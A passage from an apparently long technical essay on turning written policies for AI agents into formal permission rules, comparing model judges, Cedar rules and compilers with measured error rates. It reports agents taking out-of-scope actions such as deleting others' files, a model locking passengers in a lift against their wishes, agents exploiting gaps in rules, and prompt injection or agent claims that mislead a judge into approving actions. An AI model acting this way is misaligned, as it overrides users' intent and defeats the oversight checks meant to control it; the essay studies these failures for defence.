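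The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the tools had returned. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the limit. For example, the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to one particular software component. The same judges reconsidered the same actions:

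| Judge | Missed, original request | Missed, limit stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limit stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

This result is evidence against the fourth view's most attractive claim, that a model can supply what people leave unsaid. But the limits came from an answer key, and some were nearly arbitrary. Another user might have wanted everyone's old files deleted, and a careful human colleague given only the original request might also have guessed wrong, or stopped to ask.

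When the agents repeated all the tasks with added sentences stating the limits, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, so the judges had no violations to catch. This result is more encouraging for the idea that models can apply a clearly stated rule without a formal translation. However, these maintenance tasks didn't include an attacker or test what would happen if the agent lost those sentences during a long session. The sentences also named exact owners, environments and components, which a Cedar rule could have checked.

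### Different judges, different readings

A formal rule fixes the set of allowed requests, even if nobody has listed them, whereas a judge may allow a request once and refuse it the next time. Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's judge the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times with the original requests, and it missed 13, then 10, then 16. An organisation can estimate how often such a judge will allow a type of request, but can't prove that it never will.

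Different models also interpret the same rule differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 56 rules adapted from an earlier version of Claude's constitution. Five open-weight models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with the rules. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For two of those 20, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of conversations.

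To measure disagreement more finely, He and colleagues used entropy. If *P*(*y*) is the share of judges that give verdict *y*, the disagreement is

*D* = −Σ *P*(*y*) log *P*(*y*)

*D* is zero when all the judges agree. With five judges, two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, it is 0.72 when one judge dissents and 0.97 when two do.

Courts have a similar problem, and lawyers have developed principles for reading statutes. A narrow reading keeps close to the words, while a broad one follows the purpose behind them. He et al. found that the models leaned towards broad readings by default, though not for every rule. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, they told all the model judges to use the same principle of interpretation, trying 12 principles in turn. Giving no principle produced the most disagreement, or nearly the most, for all five rules. But the principle that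 reduced disagreement most depended on the rule, and some principles barely helped.

These rules are much vaguer than most company policies, and the judges were fairly small models by 2026 standards, so the figures probably overstate how much current judges would disagree about a refund limit. Judges can also agree on a reading that the rule's author didn't intend. For example, five judges might all read the payment rule's "unless" clause broadly when the director meant it narrowly.

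Applying a rule according to its purpose can also produce results that the people who wrote it would hate. In a demonstration by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, one of which forbids a robot from letting a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger had mentioned a deadly virus and an order to stay indoors. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, the model locked them in the lift for their own safety. It later released them, after reasoning that keeping them there might do more harm than good.

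The other remedy from He and colleagues is to rewrite an ambiguous rule until simulated readers with different principles agree about it. This also improved consistency. Like Google's advice on wording, this remedy keeps the rule in ordinary language but makes it more like a formal rule.

Using a judge also adds delay. Yu and colleagues rebuilt an earlier system, PolicyGuard, in which a judge reads the whole conversation before every tool call that would change a record. In 250 simulated airline conversations, the judge made 347 checks and increased the average running time by 74%. Their own engine, NOMOS, takes microseconds per decision. However, they were testing a rival to their own design, and other judges may be faster. Auto mode reduces the delay by skipping low-risk actions and settling most of the rest with the one-word answer. Changing the judge model is another risk. Yu and colleagues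 note that PolicyGuard's developers saw its quality fall when they replaced theirs.

### What the judge is allowed to read

The main security objection to judges is that the text they read can mislead them. If a judge reads an attacker's document, the same instruction that misled the agent may also mislead the judge. The agent can mislead the judge too, by writing that the user has already approved an action or that a file is safe to delete.

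Anthropic's auto mode hides that text from the judge, which sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or what its tools returned. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to a website. The judge doesn't see the file, but it sees the agent try to send passwords somewhere the user never mentioned, which is reason enough to block the attempt. Hiding the user's messages as well reduced misses further, but the judge then blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

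When one agent delegates work to another, its instruction looks like a user request in the second agent's context, so everything the second agent does may seem authorised. Auto mode therefore also checks the instruction when the first agent hands it over, while the judge can still compare it with what the user said.

Anthropic commissioned tests in which none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge protects users, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time, on average, against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks. Another test bypassed the agent's own resistance by inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. The judge missed 12% of these attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the improvement came from giving the judge more information about its environment,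 such as whether a code repository is public.

Hiding text from the judge can also hide facts it needs. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job 123, the judge can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this matters most when the rules are clear. They gave nine models the same instructions for judging the recorded actions. Seeing what the tools had returned cut misses from 9% to 2% when the limits were stated, presumably because the judge could then check who owned a file, but it didn't reduce misses overall when the limits were unstated. The recordings contained no attacks on the judge, so the results don't measure the risk of letting it read more.

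### A formal rule with one question for a model

A narrower approach uses a model to judge only a small part of the rule and keeps the rest exact. In the payment example, the finance director might add that the agent may pay only for goods the company ordered. Suppliers describe goods in their own words, so a program can't simply compare the invoice with the order. A model could decide whether the goods on the invoice are the ones the company ordered.

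Let *b* again stand for business hours, *n* for the office network and *a* for an approved invoice. Let *J* be true if the model says that the invoice matches the order. The rule becomes:

*b* ∧ (*n* ∨ *a*) ∧ *J*

Because *J* is joined to the rest by "and", the model's only possible effect is to refuse payments that the exact rule would have allowed. A supplier might plant text in the invoice that makes the model answer yes, but the agent still couldn't pay at night. A solver can prove this without any information about the model, by treating *J* as a field that may be true or false.

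The position of *J* matters. If the director instead let a matching order replace approval, the rule would be:

*b* ∧ (*n* ∨ *a* ∨ *J*)

Now a supplier who fools the model can get an unapproved invoice paid from outside the office.

Sapien's narrow questions to a judge model, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, are limited in the same way. The document may contain an attacker's text that influences the judge's answer, but Tiffany and colleagues point out that data checked while the agent runs can't change the criteria in the policy. They describe this kind of check as best-effort.

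The drawback is that someone has to decide in advance which questions need judgement. For example, a model asked only whether the invoice matches the order will answer yes when the agent tries to pay the same invoice again.

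## Fifth view: no set of rules holds everything its authors mean

The first four views disagree about how to convert a person's intent into rules, but they all assume that the intent exists. People who hold the fifth view argue that authors of rules often have no intent about cases they never imagined, so even a perfect method would have nothing to convert in those cases. The argument comes from legal philosophy and the economics of contracts and is much older than AI agents. Someone who accepts it can still want a policy engine, but will expect less from the engine.

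### Vehicles in the park

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the plain cases the core of the rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. Logic can't settle a doubtful case, because someone must first decide whether a roller skate, for example, is a vehicle.

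In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why a longer rule wouldn't solve the problem. People can't foresee every combination of facts, so their aims are incomplete too. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to the park. The people who wrote the rule had chosen quiet over the convenience of drivers, but they had never weighed quiet against children's fun, so they had no intention about toy cars to discover. Once the case comes up, they can consider it and choose, which makes their aim more definite. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. Principles of interpretation reduce the doubt but can't remove it, since they are also written in general words.

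Writing a rule in a formal language can move open texture from the rule to the data. If a Cedar rule tests whether an object's type is "vehicle", the answer is true or false for every request, but someone still has to decide which type to record for a toy car. Hart described lawyers doing something similar when they fix a word's meaning by a few features and apply it whatever the consequences. This makes decisions predictable, but it settles future cases "in advance, but also in the dark".

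The legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that even cases that seem plain can be in doubt. *Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses his counterexample, a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Fuller argued that nobody can tell whether the rule covers the truck without considering what the rule is for. The accounts agent's second payment of the same invoice is a similar case. The invoice is approved, so the rule's wording clearly permits the payment.

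*Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on formalising law, accepts that a rule with open texture may have no single correct formal version. It argues that a suitable version can still exist, because people can interpret the rule first and then formalise their interpretation. This works for cases that somebody has considered, but nobody had considered the toy car.

### The vase in the robot's path

Contracts have the same problem. A complete contract would specify what each side must do in every circumstance. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people almost never write one: they can't think of everything, drafting is expensive, and some terms depend on facts that a court could not check. For example, a buyer who promises to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday presumably doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas, though the promise doesn't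 exclude them.

Such contracts work because courts and social norms fill the gaps. Suppose a company pays someone for each box they carry across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around this one because breaking it could mean paying for the damage, losing future work or feeling ashamed. A robot that earns a reward only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

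Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will need machines that can consult norms from outside their own objective, as the worker does. They don't think engineers can simply build in the right norms, because the right answer depends so much on the situation. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, perhaps nobody cares about the vase. But if those people consider the vase sacred, they may believe that breaking it will make their recovery less likely.

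Their paper is about reward functions, the numerical objectives that some AI systems learn to maximise. The comparison with agents isn't exact, because a reward defines a machine's goal, whereas a rule only limits what an agent may do. A modern language model has also learned enough about vases from its training text to avoid this one without instructions, but the policy engine that checks its tool calls lacks that knowledge, as the robot does.

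Gaps in the rules may also do more harm when an AI agent does the work. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that agents exploit omissions systematically, because they try solutions orders of magnitude faster than people. It adds that developers can't assume agents will reliably apply tacit knowledge missing from the written requirements.

Some gaps are deliberate, so an incomplete policy is not always a drafting failure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list cases in which the parties could write a fuller contract but choose to wait for better information, or to leave a question to a court that will know more by the time the question arises.

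### Unspoken, undecided and contested intent

The argument combines three claims that are easy to confuse: some intent is unspoken, some is undecided and some is contested.

The finance director doesn't want to pay an invoice twice, but hasn't said so and would do so at once if asked. A well-informed reader might also guess it. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, measured how well readers can make such guesses. They hid a term that the parties to a real contract had negotiated, described a situation in which it would matter, and asked readers to predict the term. Ordinary people were right about half the time, experienced lawyers 59% of the time, and language models 88% of the time.

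That is strong evidence that not every unwritten wish is lost. But the models did much better on commercially normal terms than on unusual ones, where they were right about 60% of the time. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that around two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about such deals and one-third from the wording of the particular contract. A model may therefore be a good guide to what most finance directors want but a weaker guide to how this director differs from them. This would help explain why the judges that Yang and colleagues tested (see the fourth view) missed so many limits that applied only to one user's task.

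The people who wrote the park rule hadn't decided about toy cars. The contract experiment can't show how well a model handles such cases, because the parties had agreed on every hidden term. Arbel and Hoffman infer that models could also predict many terms that the parties never drafted but might have. If the parties never had a view, such a prediction may still be sensible, but nobody can check it against one. An organisation that adopts the prediction is then making a new policy, and someone with authority has to make that decision.

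Arbel and Hoffman suggest that parties run a draft contract through an agreed model before they sign it, to see what the model would infer from each omission. A company could do the same with a written policy before giving it to an agent. This would let the drafters decide some points they had overlooked, at least for the situations that a person or the model proposed testing.

Other intent is contested because people have decided what they mean but disagree. *Metis AI* (2026) borrows the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term "essentially contested concepts" for concepts such as fairness and justice, whose correct use people can legitimately dispute forever. An instruction to treat customers fairly has no definition that everyone would accept, so any formal version favors some people's definition over others'. The vagueness may even be why people agreed to the instruction. He et al. note that legislators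 are more willing to pass a statute with several possible meanings, because each can have their preferred one in mind. Asking them for an exact definition would reopen their disagreement.

These differences affect fidelity, which depends on *M*, the set of requests that a rule's authors meant to allow. An unspoken wish is still part of *M*. An undecided request is neither in *M* nor outside it, so allowing it isn't over-permission and refusing it isn't over-refusal. For a contested request, different people have different versions of *M*.

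### Where the ambiguity goes

*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) accepts much of this argument but still recommends writing intent down in a structured form. It proposes that an organisation turn each partly specified request into four documents, called contracts, which cover what the task means, what evidence the agent may use, what method it may follow, and what it has authority to do.

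Their example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." The first document requires the traveller to arrive before the meeting starts, and requires the agent to ask for the meeting time if it is missing. The second allows airline data only if it is less than 15 minutes old. The third sets the order of the steps and how to undo them. The fourth lets the agent act alone only on domestic trips in the same cabin class, when the new fare is at most $200 more than the old one.

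Armesto and Kolb concede that this "relocates ambiguity into inspectable artifacts" rather than eliminating it. That is still useful, because a blank field is easy to see, whereas an agent that has only the original sentence might assume a meeting time without anyone noticing. But a gap shows up as a blank only if the form has a field for it. If nobody created a field for airports the traveller avoids, the documents will look complete without one.

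The $200 limit hides a different kind of ambiguity. It replaces a vague idea of a reasonable fare with an exact number, and a reader of the finished rule can't tell whether its author thought hard about the number or just picked a round one. Armesto and Kolb warn against formalising away norms that are tacit, contested or changing quickly. In such cases, they want the process to show that the question is unsettled. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and both are executives at a company that develops related software.

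Ambiguity in the original text also limits what anyone can prove about a translation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the natural test of correctness. Let *N*(*s*, *a*) be the decision that the written policy gives for action *a* when the system is in state *s*, and let *P*(*s*, *a*) be the formal policy's decision. The translation is correct if

*N*(*s*, *a*) = *P*(*s*, *a*) for every action *a* and every state *s* that the system can reach.

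A solver can calculate *P*, but nobody can run the test directly because an ambiguous sentence doesn't give a single value for *N*. The paper asks whether restricting how people write the original policy could make the test reliable enough to be useful. Such a restriction would move the ambiguity again, to the author's choice between the permitted phrases.

### Counting what a program can check

The philosophical argument shows that gaps will always exist, but not how many there are in practice. For *ActPlane*, the system in which coding agents write some of their own rules, Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 software projects. They found 2,116 statements, of which 64% were policies that required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent did. The rest were descriptions, such as which programming language the project uses.

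| | Number | Share of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| All policies | 1,361 | 100% |
| Policies about something a system can observe | 1,127 | 83% |
| Observable policies that need no further context | about 298 | about 22% |

The last row follows from the finding that 26.4% of the 1,127 observable policies were self-contained. "Never push to main directly" is one of these, since it names both the forbidden action and the project branch it applies to. The second row excludes an instruction that the agent explain its reasoning before making changes, because that concerns how the agent communicates.

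Even the 22% figure holds only if the checker can read the contents of files. ActPlane's rules cover only commands, file access and network connections. The study's breakdown implies that about 6% of the policies were both self-contained and enforceable by ActPlane.

These figures support the fifth view less strongly than they appear to, because most of the shortfall comes from things people knew and didn't write down. Of the observable policies, 64.2% depended on facts about the project, such as which command runs "the full test suite". Somebody on the project could supply that fact in a few seconds. Only 9.4% depended on the current task, as in "Do not update dependencies without approval", where the approval may not exist until someone asks for it. The study didn't count policies whose authors were undecided or disagreed.

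Zheng and colleagues chose popular public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, with a median of about 20,000 stars (bookmarks from users), and gave priority to recent projects about AI agents, so the figures don't show how a bank's lending rules or a hospital's drug policy would score. People wrote these files for agents that can read the rest of the project, so they had little reason to spell out every command. Language models extracted and labelled the statements, and people checked a sample of 100. The count also gives a ban on exposing passwords the same weight as a preference about code style.

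### Hong and colleagues' three policies

In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) reached a much higher figure by starting with clearer policies. They first reviewed 80 test suites for the safety and security of agents. In 61% of them, the agent received no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing "anything unsafe" without defining "unsafe".

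They tried to work out the missing rules from the tests, but the tests sometimes conflicted. In one suite for sales software, the agent is supposed to refuse the question "Considering recent discussions, should this lead be considered qualified?" on privacy grounds, but in another task it is supposed to answer almost the same question. No single rule fits both. Either the suite's developers had not decided what privacy required, or they had a distinction in mind that the wording didn't convey.

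Hong and colleagues then classified the requirements in three policies that were specific enough to check. They left out sentences that weren't requirements on the agent, then counted a requirement as enforceable if ordinary program code could plausibly enforce it.

| Policy | Requirements on the agent | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
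| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

For 88 of the 93, simple checks were enough, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The 33 requirements that code could not enforce fell into four groups. Some concerned the agent's tone, some barred it from making up information, some required it to collect information in a certain order during a conversation, and some took common sense to apply. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and someone has to judge what counts as an explicit request.

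The medical policy is the one that Mondl and colleagues later translated automatically. Of its 88 rules, 31 gave background information, concerned the wider system, or assumed tools that the agent didn't have. Code could plausibly enforce 34 of the other 57, and Hong and colleagues wrote checks for 23 of them. The test suite already enforced one, and the remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for different drugs. A medical expert could have supplied those details, so this was another case of unspoken intent. The often-quoted comparison of 23 with 88 makes the policy look harder to enforce than it was.

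The 74% and the 22% are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Zheng and colleagues asked whether a policy could be enforced from its text alone, whereas Hong and colleagues let a programmer fill in details from the agent's tools and data. The share of coding policies that concern something observable, 83%, is a closer match for the 74%. Hong and colleagues also studied agents with a narrow job and a fixed set of tools, and only five of the 80 test suites had general rules specific enough to qualify. Language models wrote most of the medical policy from a prompt that asked for verifiable rules.

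### A rule for the edges and a person for the rest

People who favour formal rules can accept all of this and reply that a rule doesn't have to contain everything its authors mean. It can permit clearly acceptable actions, forbid clearly unacceptable ones, and send the rest to a person. Under deny-by-default, a case nobody considered usually matches no permission, so the agent can't act on it alone.

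Hart's chapter gives this reply some support. He argued that rules work well where one easily recognised feature nearly always matters more than everything else. Killing is his main example, because the exceptions, such as self-defence, are few and fairly simple to state. An agent that deletes a company's only backup is a similar case. Hart added that some rules work because people need a clear answer more than a particular one, as with which side of the road to drive on. Many spending limits are like this. A company may not care much whether its cap is $2,000 or $2,500, as long as everyone knows what it is.

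Rule authors can also replace a vague requirement with a narrower one that a program can check. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the airline's compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". This is easy to enforce, but it would refuse a customer who wrote "I'd like some money back for the delay". Hong and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between the effort of enforcement and the remaining risk. In all their tests, agents finished at least as many tasks with the checks as without them, perhaps because the error messages explained what to fix.

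Armesto and Kolb call the set of actions that an agent may take alone its delegation envelope. In the travel example, the agent may hold a new fare and draft a message to the traveller. It should ask about an increase close to the $200 limit, and it can't change an international trip without approval. For cases that need judgement, they propose a threshold that rises with the possible harm. The agent may take action *a* alone only if

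Pr(*a* is authorised) ≥ α(*h*)

where *h* is the severity of the action and α never falls as *h* rises. A typing correction might need little confidence and a bank transfer a great deal. But if a language model estimates the probability, this part of the rule has the same weaknesses as a judge model.

### When most cases are unclear

Passing unclear cases to a person works well when there are few of them. Suppose an agent makes 400 tool calls a day. If its rules settle 95% of them, a person must review 20. If the rules settle only 60%, the person must review 160, which would take two hours and 40 minutes at one minute each. People grow careless when they have to answer that many prompts. Armesto and Kolb describe an agent that refers everything to a person as "safe but unusable".

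An organisation can't use the 22% or the 74% to estimate how many calls its staff would have to review, because both are percentages of policies, not requests. A single unclear policy about emails could affect hundreds of calls a day, while a clear ban on deleting backups might never apply. The best way to find out is to log an agent's requests for a while and count how many the rules leave undecided.

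More seriously, an engine doesn't detect when a case is unclear. It sends a request to a person only when a rule requires it or no permission applies, so nobody would see the second payment of an invoice. Deny-by-default therefore protects against unexpected actions outside the permissions, but not against unexpected cases inside them, where Fuller's objection applies. Narrower permissions would catch more of these cases but would also send more ordinary payments to a person.

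The workload can fall if the organisation learns from the answers. Hart compared applying a rule to a doubtful case with following precedent, because each decision gives later ones something to build on. If the director decides that the agent may pay a deposit before the goods arrive, someone can add a rule for deposits, and the next deposit needs no approval. He et al. point out that courts and legislatures also leave records that help people interpret rules later, and that the AI systems they studied lack an equivalent. A log of the reasons for each approval would provide one. This helps only when similar cases recur, so an agent that handles invoices will benefit more than a general assistant whose tasks are different every day.

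Referring a contested case to a person produces a decision but doesn't resolve the disagreement. If two managers have different ideas of what is fair to a customer, the decision will depend on which of them receives the request.

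## How often a translated rule means something else

Even when people have decided what they want and written it down clearly, the formal version can mean something else. In the earlier Cedar example, if the payment rule's office-network exception is written as a separate permission, it also lifts the limit on hours, so payments from the office go through at night. Both permissions are valid Cedar, and each looks like an accurate translation of part of the original sentence.

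A solver can find the mistake if it has something to compare the rules with. Zhou and colleagues pair every requirement in their dataset with a list of checks. This requirement, which they write for finance managers, has five:

| Check | Wrong version |
|---|---|
| In business hours, a manager outside the office network can pay an approved invoice | passes |
| In business hours, a manager on the office network can pay any invoice | passes |
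| Only managers can pay, and outside the office network only approved invoices | passes |
| Nobody can pay outside business hours | fails |
| At least one legitimate payment gets through | passes |

Four out of five sounds respectable, but the rule would still let a manager pay an unapproved invoice at midnight.

### One policy in three

Zhou and colleagues wanted to train a small model to write Cedar, so they needed many requirements with known answers. They sampled structured specifications from 44 domains, such as invoice approval, and GPT-5.5 turned each one into ordinary prose. AutoCedar, the system that builds floors and ceilings from written requirements, then produced a schema, a list of checks and a policy that passes them. The researchers set aside 375 of the 5,800 scenarios for testing. Each model received the prose and the schema and had one attempt at writing the policy, without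 feedback.

| Model | Valid Cedar | Fully correct | Average share of checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 45.1% | 2.7% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained | 99.2% | 46.9% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained | 99.7% | 48.0% | 81.7% |

The two frontier models rarely made syntax errors. About two-thirds of their policies would load into a policy engine but decide some requests wrongly.

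A policy is right only if every part of it is right, so small error rates add up. Suppose a policy has 30 clauses and a model translates each one correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the whole policy is right is

0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55

The policies in this test are much smaller, with a median of seven checks across the dataset, but the frontier models passed only about 70% of the checks. If each check passed independently with 70% probability, about 8% of policies (0.7⁷) would pass all seven. The actual share was about a third, so the failures must cluster, with the models getting some requirements entirely right and failing several checks at once on others. The averages imply that the policies GPT-6 Astra got wrong still passed about 56% of their checks.

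More of the failures came from allowing too much than from allowing too little. GPT-6 Astra failed 35.7% of the checks for over-permission and 20.3% of those for over-refusal. Claude Opus 5 failed 39.6% and 12.4%, respectively. Over-permission is the more dangerous error because it is harder to notice.

After training, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, outperformed both frontier models. Training it to imitate 4,386 verified policies brought it to 42.9%. Further training on requirements it kept getting wrong, with a failed check and usually a counterexample as a hint, added four points.

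Feedback at the time of use helped far more. When the trained 9-billion-parameter model was given the checks its policy had failed, two rounds of correction raised its score from 46.9% to 70.4%. A second attempt raised the score only to 50.4% when the model was told just that the first had failed. The failed checks come from the answer key, so an organisation can get this benefit only if it has already worked out, in formal terms, what its policy should allow.

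### What the answer key leaves open

In this test, a policy is "correct" if it passes checks that another model generated and that the model under test never saw. Nobody has proved that those checks match the prose.

In AutoCedar's own evaluation, 19 of 200 targets were wrong, which gives a rough idea of how often the checks themselves might be wrong. That evaluation used a different model and different prose, but a similar rate here would make about a tenth of the answer keys wrong, far too few to explain a failure rate of two-thirds.

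Ambiguity is harder to rule out. A requirement can have two reasonable readings, but the checks test for only one. Zhou and colleagues reworded the payment requirement for their paper to state the allowed and denied cases explicitly, which suggests that the dataset's wording was less explicit. Some of the failed policies may therefore be defensible readings of an unclear sentence.

This matters most for the comparison between trained and untrained models. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the trained models may partly have learned how the dataset's pipeline reads ambiguous requirements. They also tested a partly trained 9-billion-parameter model on an invented organisation with a fixed schema and changing rules. The model solved 7.8% of the test cases before training on 1,024 examples from that organisation, and 94.9% after. The result is encouraging for a company that can produce a thousand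 verified examples, and it suggests that much of what the model lacked was familiarity with one organisation's rules.

Training transferred to CedarBench, which Vatsa and colleagues built separately. The small model wrote no valid Cedar there before training and got 43.4% of policies right afterward. Zhou and colleagues didn't test the frontier models on CedarBench, so it's unclear whether the trained model would also outperform them there.

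The test is also easier in some ways than a real company policy, because most of its scenarios involve a single action and none depends on what happened earlier in a session.

### Why other tests give higher figures

Other studies report that models translate policies correctly two-thirds, nine-tenths or 96% of the time, but most of them test an easier task or score it more leniently.

The error rate depends partly on the text being translated. In AutoCedar's evaluation, where the prose was unusually explicit and no model had written the reference policies, a model that wrote Cedar directly was right in 66% of cases. Vatsa and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which reasoning models produced policies equivalent to the originals 93.7% of the time, compared with 45.8% for models without reasoning. That test used round-trip generation, which presumably means that the models worked from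 descriptions of existing policies. Such descriptions can list every condition, but people who write requirements often leave some out.

Studies also differ in how much text they score at once. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) translated 714 sentences from the requirements of hospital, university and conference software into access graphs. In this format, from the US standards institute NIST, links between groups of users and groups of resources represent permissions. They judged 95.7% of the translations faithful. If a policy had 30 such sentences and the errors were independent, all the translations would be faithful only 27% of the time.

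The scoring rule matters just as much. The same output scored 44.5% when Habib and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it exactly matched an annotator's version. Exact matching penalises harmless differences, such as writing `appointment_details` where the annotator wrote `appointment_detail`, and it can reverse a ranking. On the 54 sentences about conference software, Habib and colleagues' system matched the annotator 29.6% of the time, while a rival method that was told each sentence's rule type matched 74.1%. But all of their system's translations were judged faithful, compared with 79.6% of the rival's. A person has to judge faithfulness, and here the researchers did so themselves, with help from a language model and with the source of each translation hidden.

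The solver used by Zhou and colleagues ignores names and wording and compares only which requests a policy allows. This makes it fairer than exact matching but stricter than scoring sentence by sentence, because one wrongly decided request fails the whole policy.

### Rules that cannot work

All these studies score finished policies. Yu and colleagues looked instead at the defects in individual rules before anything enforces them. Their system, NOMOS, compiles a written policy in four passes:

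1. Conventional software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model, Gemma 4 26B, turns clauses into candidate rules. It must choose each rule's condition from a fixed list, and it does the whole job five times so that the compiler can drop rules that appear in only a minority of runs.
3. Conventional software compares each candidate with the definitions of the agent's tools, then repairs or rejects the ones that could not work.
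4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with its source sentence, and a log of every repair.

In an earlier version, the model wrote conditions freely and sometimes got them backwards, so a rule blocked the case the policy permitted. The fixed list eliminated this error. The model now chooses only a condition from the list, and software determines whether the rule blocks an action while the condition holds or until it holds.

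One of the remaining defects was in a rule for a retailer's agent. The policy requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of every conversation by looking them up by email address, or by name and zip code. The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that look customers up, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone or used any tool. The compiler's repair exempts those two tools and leaves the rest of the rule unchanged.

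| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks a tool needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands the customer's confirmation before a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The rule tests a value that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool could ever satisfy the rule | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
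| Total | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

These are percentages of candidates, not of distinct rules. Five runs over the same policy can repeat the same misreading five times, which is why one sentence about authentication accounts for all four retail cases in the first row. A second experiment gives a better idea of what would reach the engine. With the third pass and the vote switched off, the compiler produced 14 airline rules and five retail rules. Eight of the airline rules and three of the retail rules could not function.

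A larger model made fewer of these mistakes but still made some. Of 91 candidate rules for the airline from a frontier model, six tested a value that the tool doesn't take. The same model wrote an authentication rule covering all 14 airline tools, which would have refused every call because the airline's agent has no tool for authenticating anyone.

The same kind of defect can also make a rule allow too much. For AgentDojo's simulated office, the compiler attached a rule about unknown recipients to the email tool. The rule tested the field `recipient`, but the tool's field is `recipients`. In that version of the engine, a prohibition doesn't apply when there is no value to test, so the rule would never have stopped an email. Comparing the rule with the tool's definition easily reveals this error, which a person reading the rule would probably miss.

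The third pass needs no solver and takes milliseconds. But it checks each rule separately, so it misses conflicts in which two rules each block the tool needed to satisfy the other.

### Replaying old sessions

A rule can pass all these checks and still be wrong. A telecom company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a ban on payment requests while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one.

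Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying the rule over recorded sessions in which the agent had no policy engine and succeeded at its task. The rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%) in those sessions. The same condition governed a tool that reactivates a phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The compiler could therefore flag the rule for the payment tool and keep it for the reactivation tool.

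Replay takes little work because the sessions already exist and the check needs no language model. But it is imprecise. A successful session can include calls that broke the policy, so some refusals are correct. One airline rule, which requires the customer's confirmation, would have refused five of six bookings in successful sessions. NOMOS did not flag it because it flags a rule only when the refusal rate reaches 90%. Yu and colleagues attribute most refusals under the airline and retail rules to agents that made a second change after a single "yes" from the customer.

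Replay can't find a rule that is too weak, because such a rule refuses nothing. In the travel tests, the written policy allowed the agent to create a calendar event only if the user had asked for that title and those participants. The compiled rule checked only that the user had asked for some change. So when a user asked the agent to send an email, the rule also allowed a calendar event that an attacker had requested.

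Reference rules can contain the same mistake as the translated ones. The compiler used the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" in the airline's policy to block every call to the tool that changes reservations. But another clause lets passengers, including those in basic economy, upgrade their cabin on the same flights, and the agent needs that tool to do it. The reference rules that Yu and colleagues wrote by hand also blocked the upgrades, so comparing the two sets could not have revealed the error. The researchers found it after a frontier model reviewed refused calls against the whole policy and they checked its objections against the transcripts.

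### What a check of form misses

Habib and colleagues measured how errors in a rule's meaning can escape checks of its form. They used 120 copies of correct access graphs, each with one planted error that made a permission too broad. For example, one sentence lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but the altered rule gives access to the patient's whole record.

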